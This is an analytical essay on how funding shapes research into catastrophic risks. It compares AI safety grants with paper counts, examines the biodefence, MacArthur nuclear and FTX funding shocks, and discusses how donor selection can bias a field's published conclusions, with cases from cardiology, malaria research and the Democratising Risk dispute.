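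The most striking mismatch between grants and papers is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system as it produces an answer. The data set contains only about $1 million of grants for it, while the annual count of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as it would have had at the average number of papers per grant dollar across topics.

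The ratio of 37 mostly reflects funding that the $1 million leaves out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for large interpretability projects from their own budgets. About $84 million of the listed grants have no specific topic, and Open Philanthropy's annual totals exceed its listed grants by about another $128 million. Some of that money probably paid for interpretability. The data set also counts venture capital separately, including $50 million raised by Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Adding this investment would cut the ratio to about 0.8, which would mean interpretability had slightly fewer papers than expected for its funding. Much of Goodfire's money arrived too late to pay for the papers in the count, so 0.8 isn't a better estimate. But because one company's funding can change the ratio this much, the ratio is very weak evidence about whether researchers follow grants.

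The paper counts also have problems. An earlier search for the bare word "interpretability" picked up so much ordinary machine learning that removing it cut the total severalfold. The number of papers on training AI systems on human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because companies adopted the method for commercial products. The compiler acknowledges most of this and recommends a separate count that includes each safety paper only once. That count rose from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, but it still depends on authors using the field's vocabulary, so it can't distinguish new research from relabelled research. The data set also doesn't list grant recipients in a form that would let anyone check whether they wrote the papers.

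The compiler's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is true of announced funding. Britain promised £100 million that year for what became its AI Security Institute, more than the data set records for Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together. However, several of the government entries are budgets spread over four or five years, while most of the philanthropic entries are grants already made. Over the whole period, the listed government programmes total about $339 million and the listed philanthropic grants about $415 million.

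The philanthropic figure is also far too low for recent years. The data set has no annual total for Open Philanthropy after 2024, and its 2024 figure of $28 million covers only technical safety. Open Philanthropy's own totals for AI in 2024 and 2025 add up to about $519 million, more than all the government money in the data set. Governments have become major funders of AI safety, but these figures don't show that they now give more than philanthropists.

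### When donors follow researchers

Even a perfect match between grants and papers would not prove that money drew researchers to a topic, because donors also fund topics that researchers already study. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were studying existential risks about a decade before the field's first large grants. Similarly, two of the best-known groups working on evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, began work in 2022 and 2023. They are now called METR and Apollo Research. Almost all of the data set's $97 million in grants for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025.

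In AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, funding seems to have come before the research. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, and Redwood set out its programme for AI control in 2023. But Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation, and Redwood later chose the new topic itself.

Myers faced the same problem in studying the NIH. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, he describes two pressures on the choice of topics for the agency's calls. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying, which tends to be stronger where the science looks promising. Scientists might have moved to those topics anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the money. NIH staff, however, said they used the calls to fill gaps where they had no active grants. Scientists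 may have been avoiding those topics, in which case a simple comparison would understate the effect.

Existential-risk donors could err in either direction. A fund that looks for neglected problems acts like the NIH staff, while one that asks leading researchers what to support next will tend to back work that was about to grow anyway.

A better test would compare similar people who did and did not get the money, as Myers did with his winners and losers. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could hold a lottery among the borderline ones and check what both groups were doing five years later. If most of the losers had gone into AI safety anyway, the fellowship had little effect on who works in the field. If they had gone to software companies, it brought in people who would not have worked on other risks. If they were working on disease outbreaks or AI discrimination, it drew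 researchers away from those problems. Sudden changes in a donor's wealth allow a rougher test, because a crash in the price of a cryptocurrency can reduce funding for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is.

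## Three funding shocks and what happened to research

Three sudden changes in funding have affected research on catastrophic risks since 2001. The American government multiplied its spending on biodefence after an anthrax attack, the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, closing its charitable fund. The questions in each case are whether total funding changed, whether researchers moved, whether other topics lost out, and what would have happened without the shock.

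Only biodefence gained money. The other two shocks were withdrawals, which can show how much a field relied on a donor but provide less evidence of how that donor's money had affected other causes.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, counts 22 cases and five deaths. Civilian biodefence spending across seven federal departments and agencies then grew from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the budgets of NIH centres in 1980 and 2010 and finds a lot of inertia, with NIAID as the major outlier because of AIDS and then bioterrorism.

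The episode resembles what critics of existential-risk funding fear, because large sums aimed at a rare catastrophe went into a field that mostly studied everyday disease. It differs in that the funder was a government and most of the microbes involved could not have ended humanity.

In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, from 758 microbiologists who had received NIH grants or reviewed applications for them. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organised it. The signatories complained of "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from research unrelated to biodefence. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of the NIH's own scientists then joined the criticism, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

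The signatories based their case on counts of NIAID grants in two periods. NIAID objected that the first period lasted five years and the second only four and a third, so the last column below compares grants per year.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
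| Model microbes, studied to learn how microbes work in general | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |

The correction is rough, since grants don't arrive evenly through the year, but it still leaves a substantial fall. NIAID raised further objections two weeks after the letter in a long reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The signatories had counted only grants that went through four review panels. Thirty panels were reviewing applications on bacterial physiology by 2004, nine more than in 2000, so some of the missing grants may have gone through other panels. The signatories had also relied on a public database of grant abstracts, and an abstract that mentions plague doesn't always describe a study of the plague bacterium.

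Recounting the grants for model microbes across all thirty panels would have been the obvious way to settle this, but NIAID's reply doesn't include a recount. It shows instead that total awards in bacterial physiology rose after the biodefence money arrived. That total probably includes work on anthrax and plague, which nobody had accused the NIH of neglecting.

NIAID's argument about money is stronger. According to its reply, the administration had already decided to spend the new funds on biodefence research and was choosing whether to give them to the NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the NIH could not have kept the money and spent it on other microbes. NIAID's budget figures also show no sign that it diverted money from its other work.

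| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence budget | Rest of NIAID's budget | NIH budget outside biodefence | NIAID biodefence grants | Other NIAID grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42m | $1,999m | $20.5bn | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | $1,162m | $2,445m | $25.0bn | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2005 | $1,658m | $2,646m | $26.7bn | 887 (estimate) | 3,280 (estimate) |

From 2001 to 2005, NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 32 per cent and the NIH's by 31 per cent. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other work, that work's budget should have grown more slowly than the NIH's. But growth in the NIH's non-biodefence budget had almost stopped by 2005, and Congress might have been more generous if it had not just paid for biodefence. The NIAID figure also includes HIV, immunology and allergies, so it could easily have grown while funding for a small speciality like bacterial physiology shrank.

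The grant counts are less reassuring than the budget. Between 2003 and 2005, the number of NIAID grants outside biodefence fell by almost 6 per cent, while the number of biodefence grants rose by about 80 per cent. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget was flattening. The average non-biodefence grant did grow, from about $426,000 to $495,000. Some of that increase could be a rise in pay like the one Goolsbee found in defence research, but these figures can't separate it from ordinary inflation.

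Relabelling makes all the comparisons harder. Before 2003, NIAID paid for many studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology funds. It then moved these studies to the biodefence budget, which freed money for other microbes. Biodefence funds also paid for some research on tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella. Partly as a result, NIAID's support for outside research on tuberculosis rose by 105 per cent between 2000 and 2004. The signatories had listed tuberculosis as a disease of high public-health importance, so "biodefence" grants included some of the work they wanted protected, although not the basic research on model microbes that many of them were most worried about.

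NIAID gave no data on whether researchers were leaving other subjects. It said instead that influenza specialists had helped with SARS without harming influenza research, and that it expected more people to move between fields. It also reported that applicants had similar chances of winning a grant in 2004, at 25.9 per cent for biodefence and 23.5 per cent for other work. Researchers therefore had little reason to switch for better odds, but the special calls for biodefence proposals may have attracted people who would otherwise have proposed different work.

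Dias and colleagues later studied papers on anthrax and Ebola, mainly to see whether new security laws had damaged the research. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover. After 2002, research on the two dangerous microbes produced more papers and attracted more authors, including more newcomers. But authors also came and went faster, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The money evidently drew people in but did not keep all of them. This fits Myers's finding that targeted grants change a scientist's direction only for a few years.

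The research also became much more expensive. Morse reports that anthrax research went from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, and Ebola research from 14 to 6. The figure for *Klebsiella* fell too, from 26 to 17, so the danger of the microbes doesn't explain the whole decline. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The new money came with new rules on who could handle these microbes and how. In Scientific American's *Science after 9/11*, Jerry Jaax, who oversaw research compliance at Kansas State University, complained that such rules had slowed important work. NIAID also wanted drugs and vaccines, which don't show up in a count of papers. A donor could therefore spend far more on a dangerous pathogen and get a proportionally smaller increase in research, even if every new researcher came from outside the field.

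Those results don't show what the new anthrax researchers would otherwise have studied. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026) looks at a much larger scale and finds an abrupt change around 2002 in the mix of subjects that countries research. The change affected almost every country with a large scientific community except China and Russia, and the paper attributes it to security funding after the September 11 attacks. The timing makes biodefence funding a less likely cause, because NIAID's biodefence budget did not pass $1 billion until 2003 and research takes time to publish. The mix could also have changed even if research on every subject grew.

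Miller compared the two sides' data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* in 2005 and found no clear picture. The general claim that biodefence took money from the rest of NIAID now looks fairly clearly wrong for those years. The narrower claim, that basic research on bacteria lost grants and people, is still plausible. These scientists had skills close to the ones biodefence needed, and their grants fell by about a third even after correcting for the shorter period. This is the closest of the three cases to displacement, and biodefence funding probably displaced researchers' effort within one speciality.

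### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. In early 2021 it announced that it would leave the nuclear field after a final set of grants. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* puts these grants at over $30 million between 2020 and 2023.

The effect of this depended on the size of the field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a donors' database to estimate that private philanthropy had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, with about $15 million, or just under a third, coming from MacArthur. Much of MacArthur's money was flexible and lasted several years, so grantees could use it to keep experienced staff or try something new. Several grantees had few other major funders.

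One longstanding grantee titled its response *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. MacArthur provided transitional money, as its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* describes, and its staff helped some grantees find new donors. Even so, grantees told Inside Philanthropy for *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that nuclear security was having more trouble than the other fields the foundation was leaving.

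What happened to the researchers is less clear. Toma had "very high confidence" that a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain would follow, but she also listed whether experts would move to different fields among her uncertainties. She wrote this before the money stopped, in a report that urged new donors to step in. A grant from a fund run by Founders Pledge partly financed the report. Her warning may have been right, but testing it would require counting nuclear specialists before and after 2023.

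Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was already preparing to replace part of the funding. It had hired Carnegie Corporation's former nuclear programme officer and expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore predicted that the field would be only $5 million a year short once MacArthur's last grants ended, with a total of about $42 million. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* gave a lower estimate in early 2024, perhaps $30 million. The two figures come from different people using different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that the new donors gave less than they had planned.

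Yearly totals suggest that most of the decline came before MacArthur announced its departure. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, gives figures that it attributes to the same database Toma used. Philanthropy for nuclear issues peaked at $83.7 million in 2018, fell to $33.5 million in 2020, and was $27.2 million in 2021. If the figures are right, funding in 2024 was about the same as in 2021. The fall from 2018 to 2021 is also nearly four times MacArthur's average annual giving, so MacArthur alone can't explain it. Some of the fall may come from large multi-year grants counted in a single year, or from recent grants that had not yet reached the database.

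There is no obvious later figure to compare with the one for 2024, but some new money has arrived since. In April 2025, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Carnegie Corporation, Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge pooled $10.2 million to spend over two years. That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year, and some of it may not be additional, because Carnegie was already one of the field's largest funders. The first awards listed by Carnegie Corporation of New York include $680,000 for the Atlantic Council to study deterrence and nuclear crisis management. The consortium planned a second call for proposals in spring 2026.

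Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who have promised to donate, reports that $10.8 million went into its whole catastrophic-risk programme in 2025. Some of the programme's grants supported unofficial talks on nuclear stability between the United States, China and Russia. Adding the $10.8 million to the consortium's money would count some of it twice.

There is no good evidence that AI funding caused MacArthur to leave nuclear security. The foundation said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the programme was one of several time-limited "big bets" and that it decided to end it after a midpoint review. Outside evaluators had struggled to connect the programme's focus on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium with its longer-term aims. MacArthur ended four of these large programmes within a few years, which looks like a general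 policy, so a preference for AI over nuclear weapons isn't needed to explain its exit.

AI may better explain why nobody fully replaced MacArthur. In the discussion below *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not help, since it could easily afford to double all nuclear philanthropy. The post's author leaned towards thinking that AI safety and severe pandemics were more pressing, and added that small grants in an unfamiliar area would take up staff time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2024 were about eleven times MacArthur's old nuclear budget.

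Nuclear researchers could reasonably resent that choice, but it took no money from them, because Open Philanthropy had never funded them. The donors who did come in, Longview and Founders Pledge, were motivated partly by existential risk, so concern about it brought nuclear security money that might not have come otherwise. The field suffered because it depended on so few donors that one foundation's decision to end a programme, whatever the reason, put organisations at risk.

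### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, and his colleagues launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The fund became a second major funder of existential-risk research, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other projects.

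FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Anyone who had hired people in expectation of a grant had to find the money for their salaries elsewhere. Grantees who had already been paid risked losing the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments it made before the collapse. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

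Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding. It also said it would have to be more selective about new grants in this area because more projects were competing for its money. There is no reliable public total for how much of the lost $160 million it or anyone else replaced, and no complete list of the projects that closed or never started. Some closures after FTX's bankruptcy had other causes. Bostrom's institute in Oxford shut in April 2024, but the university faculty that oversaw it had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020.

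The rise in dependence is much better documented than the closures. The senior people interviewed for *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* in early 2024 considered finding new donors a much bigger priority than before. Its author thought that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum given to Open Philanthropy, because a second large funder could back good projects that the first had missed, and people might be more willing to join a field in which their careers didn't depend on so few decision-makers. A commenter objected that Open Philanthropy would adjust its own giving, leaving the new foundation to pay for many projects that already had a funder. The author accepted that this would limit the gain, but an independent donor would still have protected grantees against the failure of a single funder, which had just hurt them.

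FTX's grants are an unusual test of whether existential-risk funding takes money from other causes. A jury found in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's customers, so much of the money should have stayed in their accounts. A better question is whether rescuing his grantees took money from other causes. The answer is unclear because Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds during 2022, the year FTX failed, which shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy turned down a project in 2023, it might have been making room for an FTX grantee, or it might just have had less to give.

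The release of ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy makes the movement of researchers equally hard to interpret. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reports a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety by early 2024, even though the field had lost one of its largest donors, which suggests that money alone did not decide where researchers worked. Some were newcomers attracted by the field's sudden prominence. Others came from organisations that had shifted their efforts, such as Rethink Priorities, a research group that set up a think tank on AI policy. That shift may have come at the expense of other topics, but the attention AI was getting explains it better than money from the collapsed fund does.

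FTX's collapse therefore shows clearly that research depended on its money, but the effects of the collapse can't be separated from those of displacement by AI. A biosecurity project that closed in 2023 might have done so because it lost funding FTX had promised, or because its staff and remaining donors had moved to AI. Open Philanthropy's records of the stranded grantees it accepted, and of the other applicants it turned away under its higher standard, would help distinguish the two.

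## How donors' choices can shape a field's conclusions

When a field depends on a few donors, those donors can affect which views appear common in it. They may fund people who already agree with them (a selection effect), or researchers may censor themselves to protect their next grant. Donors and researchers may also belong to one community with the same assumptions, so that some questions never come up.

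Selection by donors is harder to expose than self-censorship because everyone involved says exactly what she thinks, so there is no email from a nervous colleague for a whistle-blower to publish.

### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 researchers study a risk. Fifty of them think it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and the other fifty think the chance is 1 per cent, so the average estimate is 5.5 per cent. A donor funds 40 researchers from the more worried group and 10 from the less worried one. The average estimate among funded researchers is (40 × 10% + 10 × 1%) ÷ 50, or 8.2 per cent, even if the money had no influence on anyone's views.

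Anyone who knew the two funding rates could correct for this. Counting each worried grantee 1.25 times and each sceptical grantee five times brings the average back to 5.5 per cent. But donors don't usually publish the opinions of the people they turn down.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a similar case in heart medicine. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent heart attacks. He warned that the drugs could also be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and checked only whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker test. When Winkle found a possible deadly side effect and began testing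 more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after taking the companies' money. The money let him publish a great deal, and he went on to organise conferences and advise the American drug regulator. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

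Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen without any corruption. In it, 20 researchers choose between a drug that works 45 per cent of the time and no treatment, which works 50 per cent of the time. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, shares the results with her contacts and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, so the same drug might appear to work 49 per cent of the time in one laboratory and 42 per cent in another. Occasionally a new researcher replaces an old one. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but learns her methods from an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

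A company now pays for extra trials by every researcher whose methods make the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. Those researchers' results then carry more weight, and the researchers train more of the newcomers. The group becomes much less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants reduce its chances further. If everyone uses the same method, the company has nobody to favour, so its money has no such effect.

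Training lets the bias build up over time. Suppose the 100 researchers in the example all retire and each newcomer adopts the view of a funded mentor. Eighty of the next hundred would then put the risk at 10 per cent. If the donor applied the same funding rates again, 64 worried researchers and 4 sceptics would get grants, and the average estimate among those funded would rise to about 9.5 per cent. AI safety's mentoring programmes could have this effect, though real students don't always adopt their mentors' views.

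Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows in advance how each researcher's methods will perform, which no real funder could. In their own model, a company has to fund scientists to find out which of 100 produce convenient results. The company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead the whole community to the wrong answer. This is a problem for critics who want existential-risk research to include a wider range of approaches, because a wider range would give a selective donor more to choose from.

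Unlike a drug company, most existential-risk donors have no product to sell. But both models require only that a funder have a consistent preference, and a sincere belief that a danger is large would be enough to create one. Errors could also last longer than they did in cardiology, where researchers eventually counted deaths in a trial, because nobody can run a trial of human extinction.

### Selecting for quality, and sceptics who never apply

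A donor might reply that the grants went to the best researchers. If the researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent do better work, funding more of them is good judgement, and 8.2 per cent may be nearer the truth than 5.5. This is possible in AI safety, where someone who has spent years testing AI systems may be better informed and more worried than a colleague who has not.

Selecting research for quality doesn't prevent donors' choices from biasing a field's conclusions. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of clinical trials which found that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than independent studies do. The sponsored studies' methods were at least as good by the usual checks.

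Holman and Bruner also added a public agency to their model that gave grants to the most productive researchers. This made the group less accurate, because the company had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored work the company had paid for. A new existential-risk fund that judges applicants by their publications could likewise reproduce an older donor's preferences, even if it didn't share them.

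People also find it hard to judge the quality of research separately from whether they agree with its conclusions. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers papers with the same methods but different results, and the reviewers rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their own views. Existential-risk funders could test their own reviewers in a similar way, with equally rigorous proposals that favour opposite conclusions.

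Another objection is that donors can't fund sceptics who never apply. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI systems work internally, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who felt that way were unlikely to have applied for a grant.

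Suppose the 100 researchers came from a pool of 1,000 people with suitable skills, and most people in that pool thought the risk was small.

| Group | Put the risk at 10% | Put the risk at 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with suitable skills | 100 | 900 | 1.9% |
| Those who enter the field | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Those the donor funds | 40 | 10 | 8.2% |

Here people's own choices account for 3.6 points of the rise in the average from 1.9 to 8.2 per cent, and the donor's choices account for 2.7 points, which is less than half. Whatever the cause, the funded researchers' average is a very poor guide to the opinion of experts in general.

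Donors have some influence over who enters the field, since they pay for the courses and fellowships that recruit people. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the AI safety mentoring programme, rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Because MATS turns so many people away, it is becoming harder to explain the absence of sceptics by a lack of applicants. To find out whether it was selecting by belief, MATS would have to ask applicants for their risk estimates before choosing among them.

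### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

Malaria researchers had a similar argument in 2008. In late 2007, Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), wrote a memo to its director general about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of his field, which McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. Kochi said that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" in which each person's funding was linked to that of others in the group. He said it was increasingly hard to get independent reviews of research proposals because these scientists all had an interest in protecting one another's work.

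Kochi's main example was giving babies an older malaria drug when they came for their vaccinations. In early studies, this cut malaria cases by about 25 per cent. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could in rare cases cause deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. When WHO staff hesitated to recommend the treatment, Kochi wrote, the foundation and scientists it supported responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

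Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, rejected these conclusions. He said the foundation did not second-guess the scientists it backed or hold them captive, and that "we encourage a lot of external review". A WHO spokeswoman said the memo expressed the view of one department, and that the agency set its policies through committees with members from outside the Gates-funded group. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and complained of groupthink in policy groups the foundation paid for.

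Kochi was well placed to see pressure on the WHO, but he was also combative, and had lost an earlier job running its tuberculosis work partly because he offended donors. GiveWell (2009) quoted the blog Aid Watch's complaint that he had publicised large falls in child deaths from malaria that the WHO's own report later contradicted. The memo was about other matters, so this doesn't refute it. In 2010 the WHO recommended the infant treatment for parts of Africa where the drug still worked well, so the scientists Kochi accused may have been right about the medicine even if they applied improper pressure.

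The foundation had also greatly enlarged the field of malaria research. In the late 1990s, the world spent as little as $84 million a year on it, and drug companies had largely abandoned it. The foundation put in about $1.2 billion between 2000 and early 2008. Without that money, some of the researchers Kochi called a "cartel" might have worked on something else.

Critics also pointed to how concentrated the foundation's grants were. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health*, found that 20 organisations received 65 per cent of the $8.95 billion it awarded for global health between 1998 and 2007. Some recipients of its malaria grants replied, in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that this finding ignored money large grantees passed on to others. They had an interest in defending their funder,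 but their point is fair. A list of grantees also can't show whether they agree with one another.

There is better evidence that the foundation changed which questions researchers asked. It had adopted the goal of eradicating malaria, although hardly any experts expected the disease to disappear within a few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). Kochi thought mosquito nets would be a better use of the money. By 2010, according to KFF's summary, *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*, scientists were looking for a pill that would stop malaria spreading as well as cure it, and were paying more attention to a form of the disease that hides in the body and comes back. Both make sense if the aim is to eliminate every case, but a funder who wanted to prevent as many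 deaths as possible over the next five years might have chosen differently.

### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

At the end of 2021, two existential-risk researchers, Cremer and Kemp, made similar complaints in *Democratising Risk*. They worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, which both relied on the kind of donors the paper criticised.

In the paper, Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will let people become something better than human, the view that morality means maximising total well-being, and the claim that effects on the very distant future usually matter most. They argued that few people hold all three beliefs and that a field studying threats to everyone should not be based on them. They did not claim to have shown that the beliefs were false.

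In a post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She said that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. According to her, senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars tried to stop the paper, largely for that reason. Other people thanked the two for writing it but did not want their names connected with its arguments.

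Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." The post cites no lost grants. She argued that the fear did damage whether or not it was warranted, because a field in which people are afraid to criticise donors is not free.

Several funders responded publicly in the same discussion. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism's ideas. One grantmaker promised not to hold criticism like this against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted an angry reaction from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also said he wanted to fund such criticism.

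Other readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. A commenter called Rubi said it covered too many subjects and often asserted problems without arguing for them. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The paper said it was unclear why this would be more feasible than a simple ban, and Rubi found it hard to believe that none of the reviewers had offered a reason. Rubi also thought funders may withdraw support from people who consistently argue badly, but said this paper came nowhere near justifying that.

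Cremer and Kemp replied that they had wanted to list open questions, not settle them, and that nobody asked the field's orthodox papers to answer every possible objection. They said one critic had told them to concentrate on a single section and also to compare the approach with its alternatives. Rubi answered that pointing out a view's mistaken assumptions amounts to arguing against it, so Cremer and Kemp should have dealt with the most obvious replies.

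Both sides could be right, since a paper can have serious gaps and still frighten colleagues for other reasons. The post is good evidence that some senior researchers feared for their funding, because they tried to act on that fear, but it is not evidence that a funder would have punished anyone. The funders' promises deserve some weight because they were public and specific, but they can't rule out unconscious bias. A grantmaker who felt no resentment might still find the authors' next proposal less convincing than one he agreed with.

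The promises may not have reassured everyone either. In the same discussion, an anonymous commenter said that openly disagreeing would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations. If people with this worry keep quiet, published opinion will be more uniform than private opinion. In the example above, if five of the ten funded sceptics withheld their estimates, readers would see an average of 9 per cent instead of 8.2 per cent.

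Company money may push published opinion the other way. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. People avoided some projects because they doubted the company would let them publish. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are unnamed sources with complaints about one company, but they describe a formal review process, not just worry about what a funder might think. Since companies employ many safety researchers, philanthropic and company money together could push the field's published estimates in either direction.

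### When everyone shares the same assumptions

If donors and researchers already think alike, a field's conclusions can reflect donors' views even when researchers aren't afraid to disagree and donors don't select them by belief. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff and colleagues studied this in AI safety's "epistemic culture", meaning how the community decides what it knows. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

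In their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice there, and join a company or research group. She might then publish work that the next student finds on the same forum. She acquires her moral reasons for entering the field together with her views about how AI will develop. As members move into companies, universities and governments, outsiders may hear the same argument from several institutions and mistake it for independent agreement.

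This is a convincing description of how a view could spread, but it doesn't show how much donors contributed to its spread. Ahmed and her colleagues didn't set out to compare AI safety with other fields, such as climate science and economics, whose members also train their successors and share assumptions. Work outside the community is also subject to influence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the journal issue that published the research think a small group of industrialists limits what people can say within mainstream computer science.

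Cremer and Kemp use citation counts as a rough measure of how dominant one set of ideas had become. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers defining existential risk had 1,046 citations in total, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. Bostrom's papers had been out for longer, though, and some of those who cited them disagreed with them. One of his papers appeared in 2002, long before the large grants, and Cremer and Kemp note that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later wrote essays that strongly echo the same ideas. At first, then, it may mainly have been researchers who influenced donors, and the donors' money may later have helped those ideas last.

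Choosing people one already knows can have the same effect as choosing them for their beliefs. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small AI research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to deal with people he already knew. If most of the people he knew were worried about AI, preferring them could favour worried researchers even if nobody asked about their beliefs. Transformer published this criticism although it relies mainly on Coefficient Giving for funding, which is weak evidence against strict control by the funder.

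Many researchers also avoid outside review. Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, and one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others have a better reason, which is that review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. Donors didn't cause these delays, but their money lets people work without the approval of a university department or journal.

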